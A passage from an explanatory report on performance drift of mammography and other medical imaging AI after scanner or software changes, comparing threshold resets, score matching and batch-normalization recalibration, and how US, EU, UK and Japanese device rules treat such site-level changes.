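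In the stored images, the model recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic machine. Two models from different companies therefore recalled too many women scanned on the same type of machine.

### Three machines in Switzerland

A new threshold does not always restore performance. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial model, ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored mammograms from six Swiss screening sites. They first chose one threshold for all three types of machine, then a separate one for each, picking the value with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the table, "flagged" is the share of all women the model marked as suspicious.

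| Machine | Flagged, shared threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Sensitivity of the two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| Philips L50 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% | 94.3% |
| GE Pristina | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 95.2% |

The model gave Philips images much lower scores, with a median of 3 out of 100, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Lowering the threshold for Philips raised the number of detected cancers from 23 to 27 of 35, but the radiologists had found 33. Blum and colleagues conclude that a program may have to stop using a model on some machines. They suspect the model was trained on too few Philips images, since the manufacturer said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic.

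The 77.1% is based on only 35 cancers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same women they used to measure performance, which tends to overstate how well a threshold will work on new patients. The Philips result is therefore a reason for caution about that machine, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

### How often equipment changes

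Upgrades like the one in Grampian are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected image-header data from 498 British mammography machines between January 2023 and February 2024. There were seven models, and two to seven versions of the workstation software were in use on each. Radiation doses on the Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting, and only about a third of those machines used the standard dose. One department had tested 26 Hologic machines since 2011, and at any one time they were running two to six software versions between them.

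A hospital that keeps separate statistics for each scanner might therefore have to separate them by software version and dose too. This would be laborious, because manufacturers store these settings in different places in the image header, sometimes as codes without a key. Release notes for updates are not always complete either. Even the Grampian upgrade is hard to identify, because Mackenzie and colleagues give it as version 1.10.0.412, while the Grampian researchers reported a move from 1.7 to 1.8.

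Developers could avoid some of this variation by training on raw images, which change less between software versions than the processed images that radiologists read. Mackenzie and colleagues favor this, but few hospitals store raw images.

Outside mammography, some failures have come from image routing rather than image appearance. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 models that it built and uses in routine care, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The monitoring system sends an alert when images arrive from a new scanner model, but two of the clearest failures involved routing. A model that traces nerve fibers stopped receiving scans after an MRI series was renamed, and a prostate model stopped running after a change in the computer system. The team corrected the routing for the first and retired the second because a replacement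 was already available. Adjusting a threshold or recalibrating the batch-normalization statistics would not have fixed either failure.

### What before-and-after comparisons can attribute to the scanner

A before-and-after comparison can attribute a change to the scanner only if nothing else changed at the same time. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* notes that mammography software versions may correlate with time, because hospitals install updates systematically. Patients, staff and referral rules also change over time. So do the models: *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that developers regularly update commercial mammography models, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* reports that one update gave more screen-detected cancers the highest score. Programs also change thresholds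 for reasons unrelated to equipment. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) describes a study in which researchers raised the cut-off for a normal exam from below 5 to below 7 partway through the evaluation.

The Grampian evidence is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because four machines were upgraded on different dates and the recall rate jumped at each one. A general change in the population would not follow four separate installation dates. Cancer prevalence cannot explain the jump either. About 0.8% of the women had screen-detected cancer, so even if that share had doubled and Mia had flagged every case, the recall rate would have risen by less than 1 percentage point. The upgrade is therefore the most likely cause, although it is unclear from the data which part of it mattered. The data also provide little evidence about sensitivity, because only 66 of the screen-detected cancers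 came after the upgrade.

The London trial is harder to interpret because most of the images used to set the threshold were taken seven or eight years before the trial. Kelly and colleagues list newer machines, human readers who had become more specific, and a different mix of cases as sources of drift, but the trial cannot separate their effects. In the Swiss study, the machines were used on different women at different sites. Adjusting for age, breast density and family history left an average gap of about 10 points between Philips and the other two machines, so these factors do not explain the low scores, but image positioning and other site differences might.

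A paired design removes most of these problems. Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues used one in pathology by scanning the same slides twice. Repeating a mammogram would expose a woman to extra radiation, but a hospital that stores raw images could process each one with both the old and new software and run the model on both versions. This would isolate the effect of image processing, but it would miss the effect of any change in radiation dose, which some updates also make.

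### Adjusting the output or recalibrating inside the network

A new threshold leaves every score as it was and changes only the point at which the software recommends recall. Score matching changes the scores themselves. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a version that needs no labels:

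1. The developer records the model's scores on a reference set from a familiar scanner.
2. The hospital collects the model's scores on images from the new scanner.
3. The software replaces each new score with the reference score at the same percentile.

If a score of 0.43 is higher than 87% of scores on the new scanner, and 0.27 is higher than 87% of the reference scores, the software turns 0.43 into 0.27. For a single yes-or-no decision, this is equivalent to moving the threshold so that the model flags the same share of patients as before. Matching also makes a given score mean roughly the same on every machine. Blum and colleagues worry that radiologists who read images from several machines could misinterpret scores on different scales.

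Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on mammograms from three manufacturers not represented in the training data, and it largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three. The average of the two rose from 65% to 83% on images from IMS Giotto machines, but stayed at about 80% for Siemens and 82% for GE, where matching mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. About 250 women per scanner were enough. They also simulated the gradual replacement of a scanner and a software upgrade that sharpened the images, but did not observe either in a working clinic.

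Neither method can improve the ranking of patients scanned on the same machine, because both keep the scores in the same order. Recalibration changes the signals inside the network, so it can change that ranking. In the chest X-ray tests described earlier, it raised the AUC for some diseases and lowered it for others.

| Response | What changes | Labels from the site | Effect on ranking within one scanner | Use in these reports |
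|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The cut-off | Needed to set sensitivity, but not to set a recall rate | None | Set for Grampian and London, simulated in Switzerland |
| Score matching | The final scores | None, if prevalence is stable or known | None | Simulated |
| Recalibration | Means and variances inside the network | None, if the pool is representative | Better or worse | None found |
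| Retraining | Learned weights | Usually needed | Better or worse | Suggested by Kelly and colleagues and by Blum and colleagues |

In Grampian and London, the AUC stayed high while the recall rate was badly wrong. The main fault was therefore the cut-off, which a hospital can move without changing the network. Recalibrating the batch-normalization statistics would help more on a machine such as the Philips, where the model still missed cancers that radiologists found, but Blum and colleagues did not test this.

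Both label-free methods cause errors when the patient mix changes, but the risk is smaller for score matching in screening. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 0.67% to 1.33% and the software still flagged 13% of all women screened, the share of healthy women flagged would fall only from about 12.5% to 11.9%. The developer can also choose a reference set with the same cancer prevalence as the new site.

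Recalibration does not offer that choice. Roschewitz and colleagues trained their network on a set in which 22.7% of images showed cancer, compared with about 2% in the screening sets. Recalibrating it on the screening sets would therefore risk the extra false positives seen in the worked example. The real effect is probably smaller, because a small tumor affects a channel's average much less than that example assumes.

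### Whether any product recalculates its statistics

A search of journal articles on mammography models and radiology monitoring, professional guidance, trade news and university pages found no authorized product that recomputes normalization statistics at the site and no prospective study of one. The reported responses to a scanner or software change were new thresholds and advice to retrain the model or stop using it. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests that a change in equipment or protocol could trigger a new evaluation of the model.

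The lack of reports is weak evidence that no commercial product recalibrates its batch-normalization statistics. The search found no product manual or registry entry that describes a commercial model's normalization layers, and the field studies treat the models largely as black boxes. A developer could recompute the statistics for a customer and deliver them in an ordinary software update, which a study of recall rates would not reveal. Some products may also use networks that store no such statistics. Regulators would probably need to agree in advance to the procedure used by any product that adapts automatically.

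Larger prospective studies could provide better evidence about scanner changes. The Grampian team has published one, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). The University of Glasgow also describes a British trial of several models in 660,000 women, with a start date of autumn 2025. If its investigators record every machine's software version, they could compare how the models respond to the same upgrade.

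## What regulators require of models that adapt at a site

A hospital can compute new means and variances in minutes, but if the network is part of an authorized medical device, the law restricts changes to it. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Recalibration is meant to change the network's results, so it would often fall under this rule. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. Both US and EU law now let a manufacturer plan some changes in advance and have a regulator or certifier assess the plan along with the device.

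### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the federal device law. The section lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device and, once the FDA has authorized both, make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain. The details below follow this December 2024 text. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of that edition lists the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff said in a January 2025 webinar that the plans are optional.

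The three parts are:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach.
2. The modification protocol gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

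The manufacturer also has to classify each change as global (the same in every copy of the device) or local (different between hospitals or patients), and as manual (involving a human decision) or automatic (made by the software itself). For a local change, the plan should explain which conditions at a site call for it. The FDA, which also calls automatic changes continuous learning, is willing to consider plans that include them but notes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software can change.

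Some changes the FDA considers suitable for a plan are close to recalibration. They include accepting images from new makes, models or versions of a scanner, and transforming the input data, for example through "data normalizations". Recalibration normalizes signals in every layer, not only the input, so a reviewer might not treat it as equivalent to input normalization.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a plan can cover. In one, the manufacturer of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on specific X-ray machines may add other machines under its plan after showing that performance on them is statistically equivalent. In another, software that analyzes skin lesions may move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but a thermographic camera, which the plan does not mention, would need a new submission. By analogy, a plan could cover a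 new vendor's MRI scanner but probably not a switch from T1- to T2-weighted scans unless it named that switch.

### How the three forms would be classed

The FDA's guidance does not mention batch normalization. The classification below is an inference from the FDA's definitions, and a reviewer could disagree with it.

| Form | Likely class | Role of a plan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-volume or per-patient statistics | Fixed algorithm | None, if the FDA authorized the device with them | Unusual anatomy or a large lesion distorts the result |
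| Site calibration | Local change, manual if a person approves it | Could cover each new calibration | Every hospital has its own version |
| Batch-adapted inference | Local, automatic and continuous change | Could only limit the changes, since nobody can test each one | A version lasts for one batch |

With per-volume statistics, every hospital runs the same software, and a scan's result depends only on that scan. The means and variances are intermediate results, like the average brightness that many programs compute before processing an image. The manufacturer would have to test the device with these statistics, but nothing would change after authorization. However, adding per-volume statistics to a device the FDA had authorized with stored ones would be a global change to the algorithm. The 41-point loss for one pair of hospitals in the tests by Dong and colleagues suggests that this change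 could significantly affect performance.

To fit site calibration within the rules, the manufacturer could list it in a plan as a local change or describe the procedure in its original submission as an installation step. In the second case, a hospital that followed the procedure would arguably be using the device as authorized, not modifying it. Hospitals already calibrate scanners this way. However, a technician calibrating a CT scanner can check the result against an object of known density, and unlabeled patient scans provide no known value to check the result against. A regulator therefore has good reason to treat site calibration as a change that needs evidence.

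Batch-adapted inference is also a fixed algorithm if the input is a batch, because the code never changes and the software discards the statistics after each batch. But a clinician orders a scan for one patient, and the parameters that process that scan change from one batch to the next without anyone checking them. A manufacturer could not make the same argument for software that keeps a moving average, because earlier patients permanently alter the model.

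The FDA also expects the manufacturer to compare each modified device with the original and with the last modified version. A department that reads 40 scans a day in batches of eight would produce five sets of statistics daily, too many for such comparisons. The manufacturer would have to show that the adaptation procedure is safe for every batch a hospital could plausibly assemble, including batches with no diseased patients, on which recalibration failed badly in the fatty-liver study.

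### What a plan for site calibration would have to specify

The FDA divides the modification protocol into four components: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The table applies the description of modifications and these four components to site calibration.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer would specify |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | New means and variances only, with all learned weights fixed; which scanners, software versions and protocols call for a new calibration, and how often |
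| Data management | Minimum number of patients in the pool, consecutive recruitment, cropping and padding as in training, an acceptable range of prevalence, and separate test patients |
| Retraining | No retraining of weights; the order in which software corrects the layers, the variance calculation and any blend with stored statistics |
| Performance evaluation | Sensitivity and specificity targets, comparison versions, sample size, and subgroups such as scanner model |
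| Update procedures | Who approves a calibration, how users learn of it, how to restore the old statistics, and what the manufacturer monitors afterward |

The FDA wants test data kept separate from development, so the test patients should be different from those in the calibration pool. The pool shapes the model even though it contains no labels. If the same patients supplied the statistics and the test results, the test would not show how the frozen statistics work for later patients.

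The consecutive recruitment and the prevalence range keep the calibration pool representative. The FDA allows manufacturers to enrich the data they collect by deliberately oversampling certain patients. This enrichment suits a test set but not a calibration pool.

#### The cost of labels

The largest problem is the performance evaluation, which needs labeled cases. The manufacturer has to show that performance is good enough, and this takes more patients than detecting a large fall. Suppose a device's sensitivity is 90% on its original scanners and the plan allows it to be at most 5 percentage points lower on a new one. If the true sensitivity on the new scanner is also 90%, the manufacturer needs about 280 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of passing, with a 2.5% risk of accepting a device that is 5 points worse. At 1% prevalence, that means about 28,000 screening scans. Calibrating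 once at each of fifty hospitals would take about 14,000 diseased patients.

The alternative is to test the procedure at a sample of hospitals with different scanners and patient mixes, then use simpler checks everywhere else. The manufacturer might use labeled data to test site calibration at 20 hospitals and require every later hospital to confirm that its share of positive predictions is plausible. The FDA's guidance does not make clear whether this would be enough. Its one example of site-specific updates is software that recommends ventilator settings. In that example, the manufacturer validates the retrained model against patient outcomes and releases it only at the applicable sites.

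Sampling would be more convincing if the plan also limited how far a calibration may shift the statistics. The software could reject new statistics that are further from the stored ones than any that passed at the tested hospitals. This limit could not separate scanner effects from patient effects, but it would keep corrections within the range for which the manufacturer has evidence.

#### Failed tests and earlier versions

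When a change fails its acceptance criteria and the failure cannot be traced to something outside the plan, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change. For site calibration, the hospital would keep the stored statistics, but the model may also perform badly with those on the new scanner. In that case, the hospital might have to stop using the software on that scanner, as Blum and colleagues suggested for some mammography machines.

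Restoring an earlier version is simple because the statistics are a small file and the weights never change. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and report clinically meaningful differences.

The FDA wants the labeling to describe the version in use, including site-specific modifications, and each new device version needs a new unique device identifier. The guidance does not specify whether new normalization statistics alone would make a new version. If they do, 200 hospitals that recalibrate once a year would need 200 new identifiers annually, and batch-adapted inference would require several new ones a day at each hospital.

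### Later US guidance

In January 2025, the FDA published a broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on managing AI devices over their lifetime and on what to include in a marketing submission. One appendix gives an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for its users. For a site-calibrated device, performance measured with the stored statistics would not describe the version a hospital runs, so the card would need separate figures or a warning.

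The FDA still marked this document as a draft in July 2026. The agency's list of guidance planned for fiscal 2026 puts the final version on the B-list, for documents it will finish if it has the resources. Guidance on change plans for all kinds of devices is on the higher-priority A-list.

The FDA has also asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices in real use. According to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*, the questions covered performance metrics, data sources after a product's release, and what should trigger a response. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The answers matter for recalibration because the change-plan guidance leaves most details of monitoring to the manufacturer. In it, for instance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why they consider one unnecessary.

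### Two tests for changes in the European Union

Most AI that reads medical images is subject to two EU laws, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), confirms that both can apply to the same device. The AI Act classifies a medical device as high-risk if it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that assesses products under EU law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers certify themselves may escape this classification.

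One notified body can assess the device under both laws, but OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* notes that the manufacturer must still apply two separate tests to each change.

#### Significant change under the MDR

Under the MDR, a manufacturer must inform its notified body of planned substantial changes. For the highest-risk devices, it also needs approval before making changes that could affect safety or performance. The MDR has no provision like section 515C that exempts planned changes.

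The term "significant change" is used mainly in the MDR's transition rules. Devices certified under the older EU directives can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, but only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. Under EU guidance on this transition, a new algorithm counts as a significant change, but an ordinary error correction or security update does not. Recalibration falls between these because it keeps the algorithm's structure but replaces its normalization statistics. If a notified body considered it significant, the manufacturer would need a full MDR certificate to keep selling the device.

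#### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the manufacturer did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. Under Article 43(4), planned changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the manufacturer described them in its technical documentation and the initial assessment covered them. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* warns that this test may be hard to align with the MDR's.

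The AI Act does not specify whether replacing means and variances counts as learning. This hardly matters for site calibration, because a planned change already falls outside the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23). A manufacturer could therefore document site calibration much as it would in an FDA plan, but it would still have to ask its notified body whether each new calibration is a substantial change under the MDR.

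The Act also leaves unclear whether the calibration pool counts as training data. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and it requires that data to be high-quality and representative. The means and variances are not learned in the way γ and β are, but they are parameters that the data determine. Treating the pool as training data would be safer for patients, since an unrepresentative pool is the main cause of harm.

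#### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) requires manufacturers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Plain recalibration computes its statistics from images without using the network's predictions, so it has no direct feedback loop. Methods that weight images by their predicted class do have a feedback loop, and so does Tent, which adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident.

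A feedback loop can also arise outside the network. If software moves suspected emergencies to the top of a worklist and then normalizes scans in worklist order, its predictions determine which patients share a batch. The batch determines the normalization statistics, which affect the next predictions. Freezing the statistics after site calibration prevents this loop, as long as the hospital does not build its calibration pool from the same sorted list.

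#### Logging and traceability

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime so that manufacturers and users can identify risks and monitor performance. The Act does not list normalization statistics among the things to record. Without them, however, nobody could reproduce a batch-adapted result, and a manufacturer would have trouble showing that its logs were adequate.

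The retention period is another problem, because the Act requires manufacturers and hospitals to keep logs for only six months unless another law sets a longer period. With site calibration, the manufacturer could include each frozen set of statistics in the technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years after the product goes on the market.

US rules require manufacturers to keep quality records for the device's expected life and for at least two years after its release. These records document the product and its changes, so they would include a site calibration but not necessarily the statistics computed from each batch.

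#### When a hospital recalibrates by itself

A hospital's technical staff could recalibrate a purchased network without asking the manufacturer, but the change would not be part of the manufacturer's assessed plan, so the hospital could not rely on that plan. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The MDR has a similar rule for anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

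Even under an approved plan, Article 26 requires a hospital that controls the input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If this duty covers the calibration pool, a hospital that supplied only healthy volunteers' scans could share responsibility for the missed diagnoses or false alarms that followed.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices now apply from August 2, 2028, one year after the earlier date given by Bird & Bird, August 2, 2027. MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, describes the change as a delay from August 2026, which was the date for other kinds of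 high-risk system.

The Omnibus kept medical devices in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product laws, so the Act's high-risk requirements still apply to them directly. The European Parliament had proposed moving them to Section B, where the requirements apply mainly through later rules under each product's own law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that machinery moved to Section B.

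LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed the same move for medical devices in a separate reform of device law, so the question may come up again. If the proposal became law, manufacturers could eventually face a single test for changes, but the MDR would still need a provision for planned changes.

The new date also affects products already in use, because high-risk systems on the market before the requirements apply generally have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that adds recalibration to an older device after August 2028 could therefore bring the whole device under the AI Act.

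### The United Kingdom and Japan

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where device law still derives from the older EU directives, so a manufacturer there faces one test for changes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In October 2023, the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published principles for predetermined change control plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. One principle is that a plan should be focused and bounded, which suits site calibration much better than batch-adapted inference. LexisNexis' *Medical Device AI across the EU and UK* (2025) covers the agency's ongoing reform of its device rules.

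Since 2020, manufacturers in Japan have been able to ask the authorities to confirm a change plan and then make the planned changes by notifying them, without a new application for approval. This notification is the main difference from the United States, where the FDA requires only an internal record of a change that follows the plan. If a model were calibrated at many hospitals, notifications would give the regulator a list of versions in use but would also add paperwork.

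### Whether the rules are too strict or too loose

Industry groups object mainly to duplication. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues for applying the AI Act's requirements through device law alone. DIGITALEUROPE says that exempting machinery from double assessment saves a typical small company up to €600,000 in the first year, and that 95% of medical technology companies are small or growing firms that still face overlapping duties. Both groups are lobbying for their members, and neither discusses recalibration, but their argument applies to it because a small developer with customers at 100 hospitals would have to apply two tests to every new set of statistics.

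A better argument against strict rules is that they put the burden on changes to the software, although the problem often starts with the scanner. In Grampian, an upgrade of the mammography machines roughly tripled the AI model's recall rate, although the model had not changed. Correcting the model could have required authorization, while leaving it alone required none. When the stored statistics are clearly wrong, patients get the worse version of the model until the review ends.

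However, US and EU law both require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and correct safety problems, and a regulator can restrict a device that works badly on one type of machine. Because review delays a correction, manufacturers also have reason to get a plan authorized before the scanner changes, though the delay does not justify skipping the evidence.

The number of parameters a change affects is a poor guide to its risk. In the fatty-liver study, replacing only the batch-normalization means and variances more than halved accuracy on an all-healthy batch from the training hospital. This result is evidence against exempting changes that leave all learned weights untouched, as some supporters of lighter rules might propose.

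The opposite concern is that plans give manufacturers too much discretion. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer decides whether each change complies with it, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether changes that follow the plan are adequate. The public summary can omit trade secrets, so a hospital might not learn what patient mix the manufacturer assumed. Burns and Steinhardt's objection to recalibration in high-stakes uses still applies unless the plan's tests include hospitals where recalibration is likely to fail.

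US law limits gradual decline in performance across successive devices. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one whose plan allows later changes, the comparison must use the version authorized before those changes. A series of slightly worse calibrations therefore cannot become the standard for comparison unless the FDA clears a device that includes them.

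In a 2020 article that the FDA cites, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should assess the whole system around medical AI, including the people and the setting, not only the product. This argument applies to recalibration because the same procedure can help at one hospital and harm patients at another with an identical scanner. A regulator that reviewed only the software would miss the hospital's choice of calibration patients, its worklist order and its separate scanners for emergency and outpatient care.
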